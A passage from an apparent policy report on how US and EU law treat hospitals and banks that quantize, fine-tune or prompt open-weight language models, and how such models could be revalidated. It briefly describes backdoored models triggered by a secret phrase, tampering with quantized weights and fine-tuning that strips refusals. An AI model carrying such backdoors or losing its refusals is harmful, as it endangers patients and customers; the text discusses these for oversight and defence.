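The hospital's best argument is that US states, not the federal government, regulate the practice of medicine. FDA rules therefore exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers when they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. The agency's 2022 guidance on medical apps gives the example of a doctor who builds an app for recording heart signals. The doctor may share it with colleagues in a group practice without becoming a manufacturer, but may not promote it to doctors elsewhere.

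However, a hospital is not a licensed practitioner. In a 2011 rule on software that stores, transfers or displays data from medical devices, the FDA said that a hospital that develops such software and uses it clinically is a manufacturer. The lawyers think the same reasoning extends to other medical software. They would exempt a physician who writes an algorithm for their own patients, but not a hospital that hires engineers to build one with advice from physicians. State medical boards discipline doctors and are not equipped to supervise software development, so exempting the hospital would leave nobody overseeing the tool.

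Health Law Advisor also describes how the FDA has stepped in when providers' activities came to resemble manufacturing. For example, when hospitals began cleaning and reusing single-use devices to save money, the agency decided this was manufacturing, and Congress confirmed its authority in 2002. These precedents are real, but the firm advises companies on FDA rules and may see more risk than the agency would.

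Laboratories have had more success resisting FDA regulation. *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) proposes that pathologists build AI tools under the system that already lets laboratories validate and run their own tests. It warns that a new FDA rule could regulate such tools out of existence, but a federal court in Texas struck down that rule in March 2025. The ruling was about laboratory tests, so it doesn't settle how the law treats an assistant that reads patients' messages.

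Corso, Kim and colleagues write in *Bridging the gap* that health systems know some of the decision support software they use falls under FDA oversight, but continue their existing practice because the rules are ambiguous and enforcement is light. They propose that hospitals and companies disclose such software publicly, and that the FDA update its guidance. Disclosure would at least let patients and researchers find out which hospitals had altered a model.

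### Drafting and summarising

Much of what hospitals do with language models falls outside medical device regulation. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Cures Act also excludes software for administrative support and electronic patient records. The FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can qualify as exempt decision support. A hospital that used an open-weight model to tidy up letters or summarise notes would therefore usually need no authorisation for the model or for any change to it. The hospital and its clinicians would still be answerable under malpractice law for the care they gave.

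Whether software is exempt depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is an imperfect guide to how much harm it could do. A summary meant only to save a doctor some reading could lead to a fatal prescription if it left out a penicillin allergy. If quantization made such omissions more common, no device rule would require the hospital to check for them.

From January 2025, federal rules required makers of certified health record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including its training data and how they had tested it. The rules did not apply to hospitals, so a hospital that altered a model itself did not have to document it under them. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these "model card" requirements.

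### The European exemption for in-house devices

European law is clearer about who is responsible. Under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance with the regulation, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that quantized a marketed triage product could easily fall under this rule.

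The regulation also has an exemption for hospitals, in Article 5(5), that US law lacks. A health institution can make and use a device without the usual conformity assessment if it meets these main conditions:

- It uses the device only internally and doesn't make it on an industrial scale.
- It doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity.
- No equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance.
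- The device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.
- The institution has a suitable quality management system, documents the device and reviews experience from its use.
- It publishes a declaration about the device.

*Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* notes that the exemption also covers modifying an existing device for internal use. The hospital might therefore be able to quantize the triage product without becoming a full commercial manufacturer. But the original product is on the market, so the hospital would have to show why that product didn't meet patients' needs. Saving money on hardware would hardly be enough, though poor results with messages in a local dialect might be.

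In December 2025, the European Commission proposed looser conditions for in-house devices. Institutions could transfer them to one another for reasons of public health, patient safety or patient health, and could keep using their own for ten years if an equivalent commercial device appeared. A draft report from a European Parliament committee would go further, applying the safety requirements in proportion to the device and dropping the public declaration. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the position in August 2026, when the legislative process was still under way.

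They think the changes would help hospitals develop and share useful tools, but they also see risks. Every medical device is meant to serve patients' health, so the grounds for transfer exclude very little. A hospital can make software look unique by adding a feature, which weakens the condition about equivalent products. The ten-year period could also leave AI tools in routine use without the outside checks that commercial devices undergo.

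Commercial developers might also use the exemption to avoid assessment. In the hypothetical chain, the vendor could supply its fine-tuned model for use under the hospital's name and quality system, and reach patients without its own conformity assessment. Freyer and colleagues therefore want hospitals to have substantive control over in-house devices. One of them works for Philips, which sells medical devices and would compete with tools built this way, but that doesn't affect whether the loophole exists.

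### Guidance from outside the FDA

In the United States, professional bodies have begun to fill gaps in device law. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health and technology organisations, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* describes it as their first high-level framework for helping hospitals deploy, govern and monitor AI.

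The framework applies to AI tools in general, so a hospital can use it for software that the FDA doesn't regulate. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a tool and checked it for bias, and whether they can validate it locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. Hospitals should also name the people responsible for monitoring each tool and test it regularly, with more attention to riskier uses. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, lists testing on local data and confidentially reporting AI safety events to independent organisations among the recommendations.

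These reports could be especially useful for open-weight models. If several hospitals ran versions of the same model and each saw one missed emergency, each might fail to recognise a pattern that an organisation receiving all the reports could see. The organisation would need to know each version's configuration, as well as the product's name, to find the pattern. The advice about vendors is less helpful to a hospital that, like the bank without a supplier, downloaded the model's weights directly.

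The Joint Commission turned the framework into a voluntary certification in June 2026. Its standards cover governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the programme certifies organisations and does not validate individual AI products. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first certification of a health network in July. The certificate is evidence that the New Jersey network has a process for evaluating and monitoring its tools, but not that a particular model recognises emergencies.

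### Which hospitals test their models

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey on information technology in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and most of those hospitals got them from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias.

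Hospitals were more likely to test models if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Independent hospitals with low margins, which depend most on other people's testing, were therefore less likely to check whether those results applied to their own patients. The survey covered predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of deterioration, so it doesn't measure how hospitals test language models. Having tested a model's accuracy once is also weak evidence that a hospital would test it again after changing the prompt or the model's numerical precision.

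### Local adaptation and the staff it requires

Hospitals have good reasons to adapt models themselves. A commercial developer may see no profit in a tool for a rare cancer, and laboratories differ in how they prepare samples. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* argues that locally developed or adapted models suit such cases, and recommends avoiding contracts that tie a hospital to one vendor. Mark Sendak of Duke University told US senators in 2024 that every healthcare organisation needs to be able to govern AI locally because environments differ (Word & Brown, *Artificial intelligence is making critical health care decisions. The sheriff is MIA*, 2024).

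Some hospitals already do this work. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* presents three AI systems built in a German hospital setting, each for a different clinical purpose. Open-weight language models are also used in patient care. The Zanzibar assistant described earlier runs on one, and hundreds of Chinese hospitals began using DeepSeek's models in early 2025, often on their own servers.

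Altering a model takes specialist staff and regulatory work as well as hardware. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, which describes a custom-built tool for detecting eye disease in Spain, recommends the in-house route only to institutions that have the resources and cannot find a suitable commercial device. They need dedicated AI and software teams who work closely with clinicians, and they still have regulatory work to do under the in-house exemption. The American Hospital Association has warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals (those that treat many poor or uninsured patients) may lack the staff and equipment to manage complex AI, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

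Small hospitals also have fewer patients to test on. A rural hospital that received ten messages a month with danger signs would need two and a half years to collect the 300 in the earlier example, and nearly five years to collect the 590 needed to compare two versions. The hospital would probably have changed its prompt several times by then.

Hospitals could share test messages or send their models to a central laboratory. In early 2024, federal health officials were promoting "assurance labs" for this purpose. The objection was that a tool tested at a major university might not work as well in a small rural hospital. Some local testing would therefore still be necessary, but a smaller set of local messages could check for obvious differences, such as dialect words for pain that the model doesn't recognise. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* suggests that vendors let hospitals try a tool on their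 own difficult cases before buying it, which would suit a hospital without engineers.

Stanford researchers Tina Hernandez-Boussard, Nigam Shah and Michelle Mello worry that medical AI could deepen inequities as easily as reduce them without a coordinated system for evaluating and monitoring it, according to Stanford Medicine (2025). Open weights increase that risk in one respect, because a poorly staffed hospital can alter a model as easily as a well-staffed one. A hospital that can't repeat the vendor's tests is safer leaving the tested configuration unchanged, even if a local version might have served its patients better.

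## When does modifying a model make a firm its provider under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, applies alongside banking and medical device law. Most of its duties fall on the provider of a model or system, and a vendor, bank or hospital can become a provider by changing one that another company made. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model will hardly ever make a firm its provider, because the European Commission has set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. A firm can much more easily become the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that scores loan applicants, but the rules for those systems won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for medical devices.

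### Models, systems and providers

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. A model is roughly the weights, while a system also includes the software that lets people use them. One open-weight model can be part of many systems, each with a different provider.

A model's provider is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges. The definition for systems is similar but also covers a firm that builds a system for its own use. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the two roles as developers and users. If the hypothetical bank downloads weights and builds its own assistant, it is the assistant's provider and deployer, while the original developer is still the model's provider.

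In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is an exception.

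The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

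### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of operations) used to train the original model. The guidelines set fallback thresholds for modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure.

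| Situation | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| The modifier knows or can estimate the original compute | One third of the original compute |
| It can't, and the model poses systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| It can't, and the model doesn't pose systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²² operations |

For most large language models, the guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

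where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical chain trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens:

- **Original training:** 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- **Threshold:** one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴
- **The vendor's fine-tuning:** 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸

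The vendor's training compute is about 1/500,000 of the threshold. If the vendor used LoRA, one pass through the data would take even less compute. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the vendor would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

If the vendor couldn't estimate the original compute, the lower fallback threshold would apply because this model is below the level for systemic risk. The vendor's compute would still be about 8,000 times below that threshold. For this model, the fallback threshold is 63 times lower than the main one, so a modifier has a reason to find out how the developer trained the model.

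The Commission considered a stricter, fixed threshold that wouldn't have covered the vendor either. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* puts it at about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 700 times what the vendor used. The final rule is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would have covered firms that modify large models sooner than firms that modify small ones.

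The bank and the hospital stay far below the threshold because quantizing the model by rounding and writing system prompts involve no further training. It is less clear whether merging models could cross it. When the Commission estimates a model's cumulative compute, it includes the training behind any weights that the model's maker combined. A vendor that averaged the weights of two large models might therefore cross the threshold with little computation of its own, but the guidelines don't specify whether this counting method applies to modifications.

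A firm can also become a model's provider without modifying it. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the distribution and use of its model, and a vendor builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission would treat the vendor as the provider. The vendor would then appear to have a provider's duties for the whole model, including the duty to summarise training data it has never seen. A vendor choosing open weights should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion.

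### What a new provider has to do

A firm whose modification crosses the threshold must document its own changes, but it doesn't take on responsibility for everything the developer did. Its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If the firm is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

The duties are heavier if the original model poses systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified version also poses systemic risk, so the modifier has to notify the Commission within two weeks and meet extra requirements for evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. Keeping the model in-house doesn't necessarily avoid these duties, because using a model for internal processes that are essential to a service for customers counts as placing it on the market.

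### Compute as a sign of lost safety behaviour

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the modification made it less safe, since training on ten examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve this problem, because one low enough to cover training on ten examples would cover almost every fine-tuned model, including those that had become safer.

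The Commission uses compute to indicate a model's generality and capabilities, and calls it an "imperfect proxy" even for those. It doesn't use compute to measure safety behaviour, and a model can stop refusing harmful requests without becoming more general or capable.

Systemic risk is more closely related to safety behaviour. Removing the refusals from one of the most capable open-weight models could raise systemic risk significantly, so under the guidelines' general test the modifier might become a provider after very little training. However, in its published answers to common questions, the European Commission says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. It's therefore unclear whether the Commission would act against someone who removed refusals with little training. The guidelines aren't binding,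 and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission set the threshold this high partly so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. It based the threshold on compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It also reasons that a modification this large has probably used a lot of new data, which justifies the duties on copyright and training content. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today but expects more to reach it as modifiers use more compute.

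The Commission also argues, less convincingly, that the original provider of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, but those effects depend on data that the original provider of an open-weight model hasn't seen.

Even so, a lower threshold would do little for the bank's customers or the hospital's patients. The duties for an ordinary general-purpose model concern documentation and copyright, so a vendor could meet them all without testing whether its model still recognises an emergency. The rules for high-risk systems are more useful for protecting customers and patients.

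### Exemptions for open-source models

The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities, giving information to firms that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. These providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

Many open-weight models may not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, because the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails this test if it allows only research, or if it requires companies with many users to get separate permission. A qualifying licence may proportionately restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The provider also can't charge for access, for example by offering the model only through a paid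 website, though it may sell optional support.

If the hypothetical developer qualifies for the exemption, it doesn't have to prepare documentation for the vendor. It must still publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on using the model, including its capabilities and limitations. The bank's validator could start from this information, but wouldn't get the detailed account of training and testing that the developer would otherwise have to prepare.

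The exemption for systems is much narrower. The Act leaves out many systems released under free and open-source licences, but it still covers high-risk ones. Releasing the code and weights of a credit-scoring tool or a medical device under such a licence doesn't exempt it from the high-risk rules.

### How Article 25 transfers responsibility for a system

A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its intended use, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. It is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make it sufficiently accurate and robust, and take it through a conformity assessment. A deployer has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system and arranging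 human oversight.

Under Article 25, which SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
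- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The definition doesn't depend on how much compute the change uses. If quantizing a high-risk system to 4 bits made it too inaccurate to meet the requirements, the firm that quantized it could become the provider without having trained anything.

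Providers can plan some changes in advance, much as device makers do with a PCCP in the United States. If a provider has assessed both a 16-bit and a 4-bit version, customers could use either without making a substantial modification. It is uncertain how this will work for prompts and adapters. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), in June the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and supply-chain responsibilities.

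When responsibility moves to a new provider, the original company stops being the provider of that particular system, but it may still have to help. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, this help includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, telling the new provider about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving it access for testing. A bank's validator would want these, and the amended Act provides for fines if the original provider withholds them.

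The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignored this condition would become the provider and have no right under this rule to the original provider's help.

### Open-source components in high-risk systems

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any supplier of a model, tool or component in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. The bank therefore needs no agreement with the maker of an open-source document-search program, but it apparently needs one with the developer of an open-source general-purpose language model.

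This requirement seems hard to apply to downloaded weights. The developer may have millions of users and no way of knowing which of them are building high-risk systems. It could try to put the necessary terms in its licence, but a standard licence can hardly promise each bank the help it needs. Because breaching the requirement can lead to a fine, a careful developer might forbid high-risk uses, and banks might prefer a vendor that will sign an agreement.

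### Credit scoring

Answering customers' questions about missed payments does not by itself make the hypothetical bank's assistant high-risk. The table shows how this could change if the bank used language models to decide who gets a loan.

| What the bank does | Its likely position |
|---|---|
| Uses a vendor's credit-scoring system without changing it | Deployer |
| Sells that system to other lenders under its own name | Provider, unless a contract allocates the duties differently |
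| Fine-tunes it in a way the vendor didn't plan for, affecting compliance | Provider through substantial modification |
| Uses the vendor's customer assistant to score applicants | Provider through a new purpose |
| Downloads weights and builds its own scoring system | Provider from the start |

Article 25 matters mainly when the bank buys a finished system. If the bank starts from downloaded weights, it builds the high-risk system itself, so it is the provider even if it hasn't modified anyone else's system. It would generally carry out the conformity assessment of its credit-scoring system itself, because only some biometric systems in Annex III currently need an outside assessor.

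How a vendor describes its product also affects who is responsible. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May, summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), say that a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses. A vendor that advertised its assistant for "all banking tasks" could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system before any bank used it to score an applicant. If the vendor's instructions excluded credit decisions, a bank that used the assistant for them anyway would take on that responsibility.

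An exception covers systems that only prepare information for a person's decision. Mayer Brown explains that pointing someone to relevant data could qualify under the draft, but making a specific recommendation would not. The bank might use a model to find an applicant's payslips in a file without triggering the high-risk rules. If the prompt also asked the model whether to approve the loan, those rules would probably apply, even though the weights hadn't changed.

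### Medical devices

AI-based medical devices that need assessment by a notified body have to meet both the Act's high-risk requirements and the Medical Device Regulation. The triage product described earlier would probably be in this group, with the vendor as both its manufacturer and its AI provider. The notified body would assess the product against both sets of requirements in a single procedure. The amending regulation requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where equivalent requirements in device law can replace the Act's.

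If the hospital quantized the product in a way that affected compliance, it could take on the manufacturer's obligations under device law and the provider's obligations under Article 25. A tool the hospital built under the in-house exemption needs no outside assessment, so it doesn't appear to meet the condition for high-risk products. But Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so a tool that sorted urgent messages might be high-risk.

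The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor would find it hard to claim this exclusion for a feature that shortens replies inside a medical device if the feature could remove a warning about chest pain.

### What applies now and what comes later

The duties of model providers already apply, but the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As of December 2026, a bank or hospital therefore can't yet become the provider of a high-risk system by modifying one.

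| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine model providers; disclosure that people are dealing with AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models placed on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products, including medical devices |

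The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, although this wouldn't delete copies that people had already downloaded.

The bank's assistant is still partly regulated in the meantime. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the duty to tell customers they are dealing with AI kept its August 2026 date. That duty doesn't require the bank to test what the assistant tells customers.

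The technical standards are still mostly unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. A firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Until the other standards appear, a bank preparing for 2027 has to decide for itself how much accuracy and robustness the Act requires.

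Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. If a vendor has sold one copy of a credit-scoring system by then, the vendor can keep selling identical copies under the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

This exemption could discourage repairs. Suppose a bank finds in 2028 that its older credit-scoring model treats some applicants unfairly. Retraining the model might correct the problem, but if the change counted as significant, the whole system would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The bank would avoid that work by leaving the faulty model unchanged.

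## What would revalidating a modified open-weight model involve?

Banks and device makers generally have to retest a model after a significant change, but none of the rules described so far sets out how to do this for a language model that one company has fine-tuned and another has quantized. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wrote the most detailed published proposals, which are intended for banks. Those proposals and the experiments described earlier suggest a workable procedure in which the institution records exactly what it is running, matches the amount of testing to the kind of change, and compares each new version with the one it first approved.

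### The Turing Institute's proposals

In *Move Fast Without Breaking the Bank*, Wicker, Szpruch and Mørk recommend that banks govern the whole workflow around a language model and record each component separately. According to *Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (2026), a summary of the paper by the consultancy iason, banks must treat updates to prompts, document collections and guardrails as model changes, because any of them can materially alter behaviour. A second Turing report, summarised in iason's *GenAI Model Risk Management and Governance in Financial Services* (2026), recommends version control for prompts and describes how banks are adopting thresholds for material changes and controlled rollouts.

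*Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) divides systems that take actions into "capabilities", components that can each perform a limited set of actions, such as retrieving documents or releasing a finished letter. A bank tests each capability once and reuses the evidence in other products. The bank tests again after changes to the model, tools, prompt or memory, incidents, signs of drift, or any expansion of what the system is allowed to do. The team that owns the product runs the tests, and independent risk staff review and approve the results.

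Senior model risk staff from several large banks reviewed the paper, but it illustrates the method with worked examples and reports no trial. Reusing evidence is also limited with open weights because the bank can modify the model. For example, if four capabilities run on the same model and the bank quantizes it, the evidence for all four is out of date.

Szpruch and colleagues do not specify how much testing each kind of change needs. The classes of change, the cumulative limit and the developer's test package described below combine the Turing proposals, supervisors' expectations and the experimental evidence, and are not an established standard.

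### Identifying the configuration

A validator first needs to know that the files in use are the ones somebody tested. The digital fingerprint mentioned earlier is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one weight out of 70 billion gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

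A hash can show that two files are identical, but not who made them. For that, the publisher has to sign the model. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation that works like this:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
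2. It lists these hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The recipient computes the hashes again and checks the signature with the matching public key.

If the check succeeds, the files come from whoever controls the key and have not changed since they were signed. They may still be unsafe. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to comply when given a secret phrase could carry a valid signature, and reading its weights wouldn't expose the problem either. OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (2026) makes a similar point about malware, which becomes apparent only when someone runs the model.

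A signature on a model's original weights can't verify a quantized copy. The bank's 4-bit file has a hash unrelated to that of the vendor's 16-bit file, so the hashes can't show that one came from the other. In an individual's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes signing both the full-precision and quantized weights and tying the signing keys to the particular copy in use. The draft cites research in which attackers tampered with the weights of quantized models that passed standard security checks, succeeding 88.7% of the time. A bank that does its own quantization can keep the settings and have a validator repeat the conversion. If the software gives identical results each time, the validator's file will have the same hash as the bank's.

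The vendor can deliver its adapter as a separate file so that the bank can check the base weights against the developer's signature, if there is one, before adding the adapter. Once the vendor merges the adapter into the weights, they no longer match the signature.

A bill of materials records a system's components and how they are related. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines it as a nested inventory of the elements that make up software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a version for AI in May. For each model, it includes the name, version, licence, hash, known limitations and lineage (the earlier model it was derived from). It can also list companies that fine-tuned the model as producers, so the hypothetical vendor would appear alongside the developer.

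The G7 list is voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help firms meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act. The reliability of its entries also depends on the people who fill them in.

| Record | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one tested | Who made it, or how it differs from another file |
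| Signature | Who signed the files, and that they have not changed since | That the signer trained the model well or described it honestly |
| Bill of materials | Which components the author says are in the system, and where they came from | That the list is complete or true |

None of the three shows how the model behaves. Some settings that affect behaviour may also be outside the model's files, so the bank should record them separately. These include the serving software, cache precision, temperature, and the quantization method and calibration text. The bank should also keep the full system prompt, a dated copy of the document collection, and the version and permissions of every filter and tool. The Turing reports recommend documenting prompts, retrieval and outside dependencies. The numerical settings are worth recording because they changed refusals in experiments.

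### Deciding how much to test

Published advice differs on which changes need a formal process. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) requires that developers test material changes and that risk and compliance staff approve them, which leaves each firm to decide which changes are material. The bank could avoid many arguments about this by recording every change and choosing the test based on which part changed.

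| Class | Examples | What the institution does |
|---|---|---|
| No new test | Moving the same files and software to an identical machine; changing the look of the chat window; restoring a complete configuration that is still approved | Checks the hashes and records the change |
| Fixed safety test | Editing the prompt's tone or length; updating documents of an approved kind; updating the serving software | Gives the same messages to the new version and the first approved one |
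| Full revalidation | New base weights, adapter or quantization; a new tool; removal of a filter; a new purpose or group of users; failure of the fixed test | Repeats the validation for the intended use |

The fixed safety test is a set of messages, scoring rules and pass marks that the validator chooses in advance. For the bank, it would include messages from customers in distress, requests for help with fraud, and harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Szpruch and colleagues recommend turning incidents and near misses into permanent tests. If the assistant once missed a hint of suicide, for example, the validator should test later versions on similar messages. Full revalidation adds new messages, expert review and a reassessment of whether the model suits its purpose.

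Under this scheme, the fixed test would run even after someone corrected a typing error in the prompt. The test can run automatically, and it saves staff from guessing which edits are harmless. It would also catch the worst edits quickly, since about 30 messages for each version would be enough to detect the damage from a prompt like Afrasyab's, which told the model to commit to a definite answer.

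Training compute would be a poor way to sort these changes. As the earlier experiments showed, training on a hundred examples can do more damage than training on thousands, so a compute threshold could put the less harmful change in the stricter class. It would also miss new prompts and quantization by rounding, which involve no training.

Benchmark accuracy is not enough to show that a modified model is still safe, because it can hold steady while the model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests. The full validation should still test accuracy, since a safe assistant that gets repayment dates wrong is of little use.

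Changes to what the system is allowed to do also need review, even if its weights and prompt stay the same. Szpruch and colleagues check whether the system has become more independent, gained permissions, become more exposed to outside users and data, or could now cause more damage if it failed. They also check whether failures would be harder to detect or reverse. After any of these changes, the earlier approval may not be enough.

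They use the same factors to place systems in four tiers, with stronger controls in higher tiers. The bank's assistant would probably be in the second-highest tier, which includes external communications. Drafting support is a typical example of the lowest tier, because a person decides what to do with the draft. The hospital shouldn't rate its assistant that low just because it only writes drafts. A tired nurse may send a fluent reply without noticing that it ignores the patient's chest pain, so the possible harm to the patient should count for more than the system's lack of permissions.

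### Limiting the total effect of small changes

To stop small prompt edits from adding up to a large decline, the bank can set a limit on the total rise in harmful answers since its first approved configuration.

Suppose the limit is two percentage points and the fixed test has 1,000 messages. The table shows invented results after four successive edits to the prompt. Each row compares the current version with the first approved one, and the last column gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

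| Version | Newly failed | Newly handled well | Rise (points) | Upper limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After edit 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After edit 2 | 9 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| After edit 3 | 14 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| After edit 4 | 19 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

No edit raised the measured rate by more than half a point over the previous version. The fourth edit still fails, because the bank can no longer rule out a total rise of more than two points based on the data. The bank can undo one of the edits or carry out a full revalidation.

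Passing a full revalidation shouldn't automatically make the new version the reference, or the rate could rise another two points each round. The approver should have to accept the higher rate explicitly and record why. The bank could also require a full revalidation after a set number of edits or a set period, because a fixed test can't detect problems that its messages don't cover.

### What the developer could supply

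A bank or hospital has to build most of these tests itself, even though the developer knows the original model best. The developer could reduce this work by publishing a test package with the weights.

| Item | Use to the bank or hospital |
|---|---|
| Reusable safety test, with scoring rules and the judge's known error rates | Run the same test before and after each modification |
| Baseline results by category, from repeated runs with and without filters | See where the vendor's version has become weaker |
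| Known sensitivities: results after common kinds of quantization, harmless fine-tuning and document search | Choose a safer method and decide where to test more |
| Signed hashes and a public list of faults | Confirm which version it has and learn of problems |

The known sensitivities would be the most useful addition. If the developer reported that one 4-bit format barely changed refusals and another cut them by 30 points, the bank could rule out the second without paying to test it. The bank would still need to run its own tests, because the vendor's fine-tuning may have changed how quantization affects the model. It would also need its own test messages about mortgage arrears, which a general developer is unlikely to have written.

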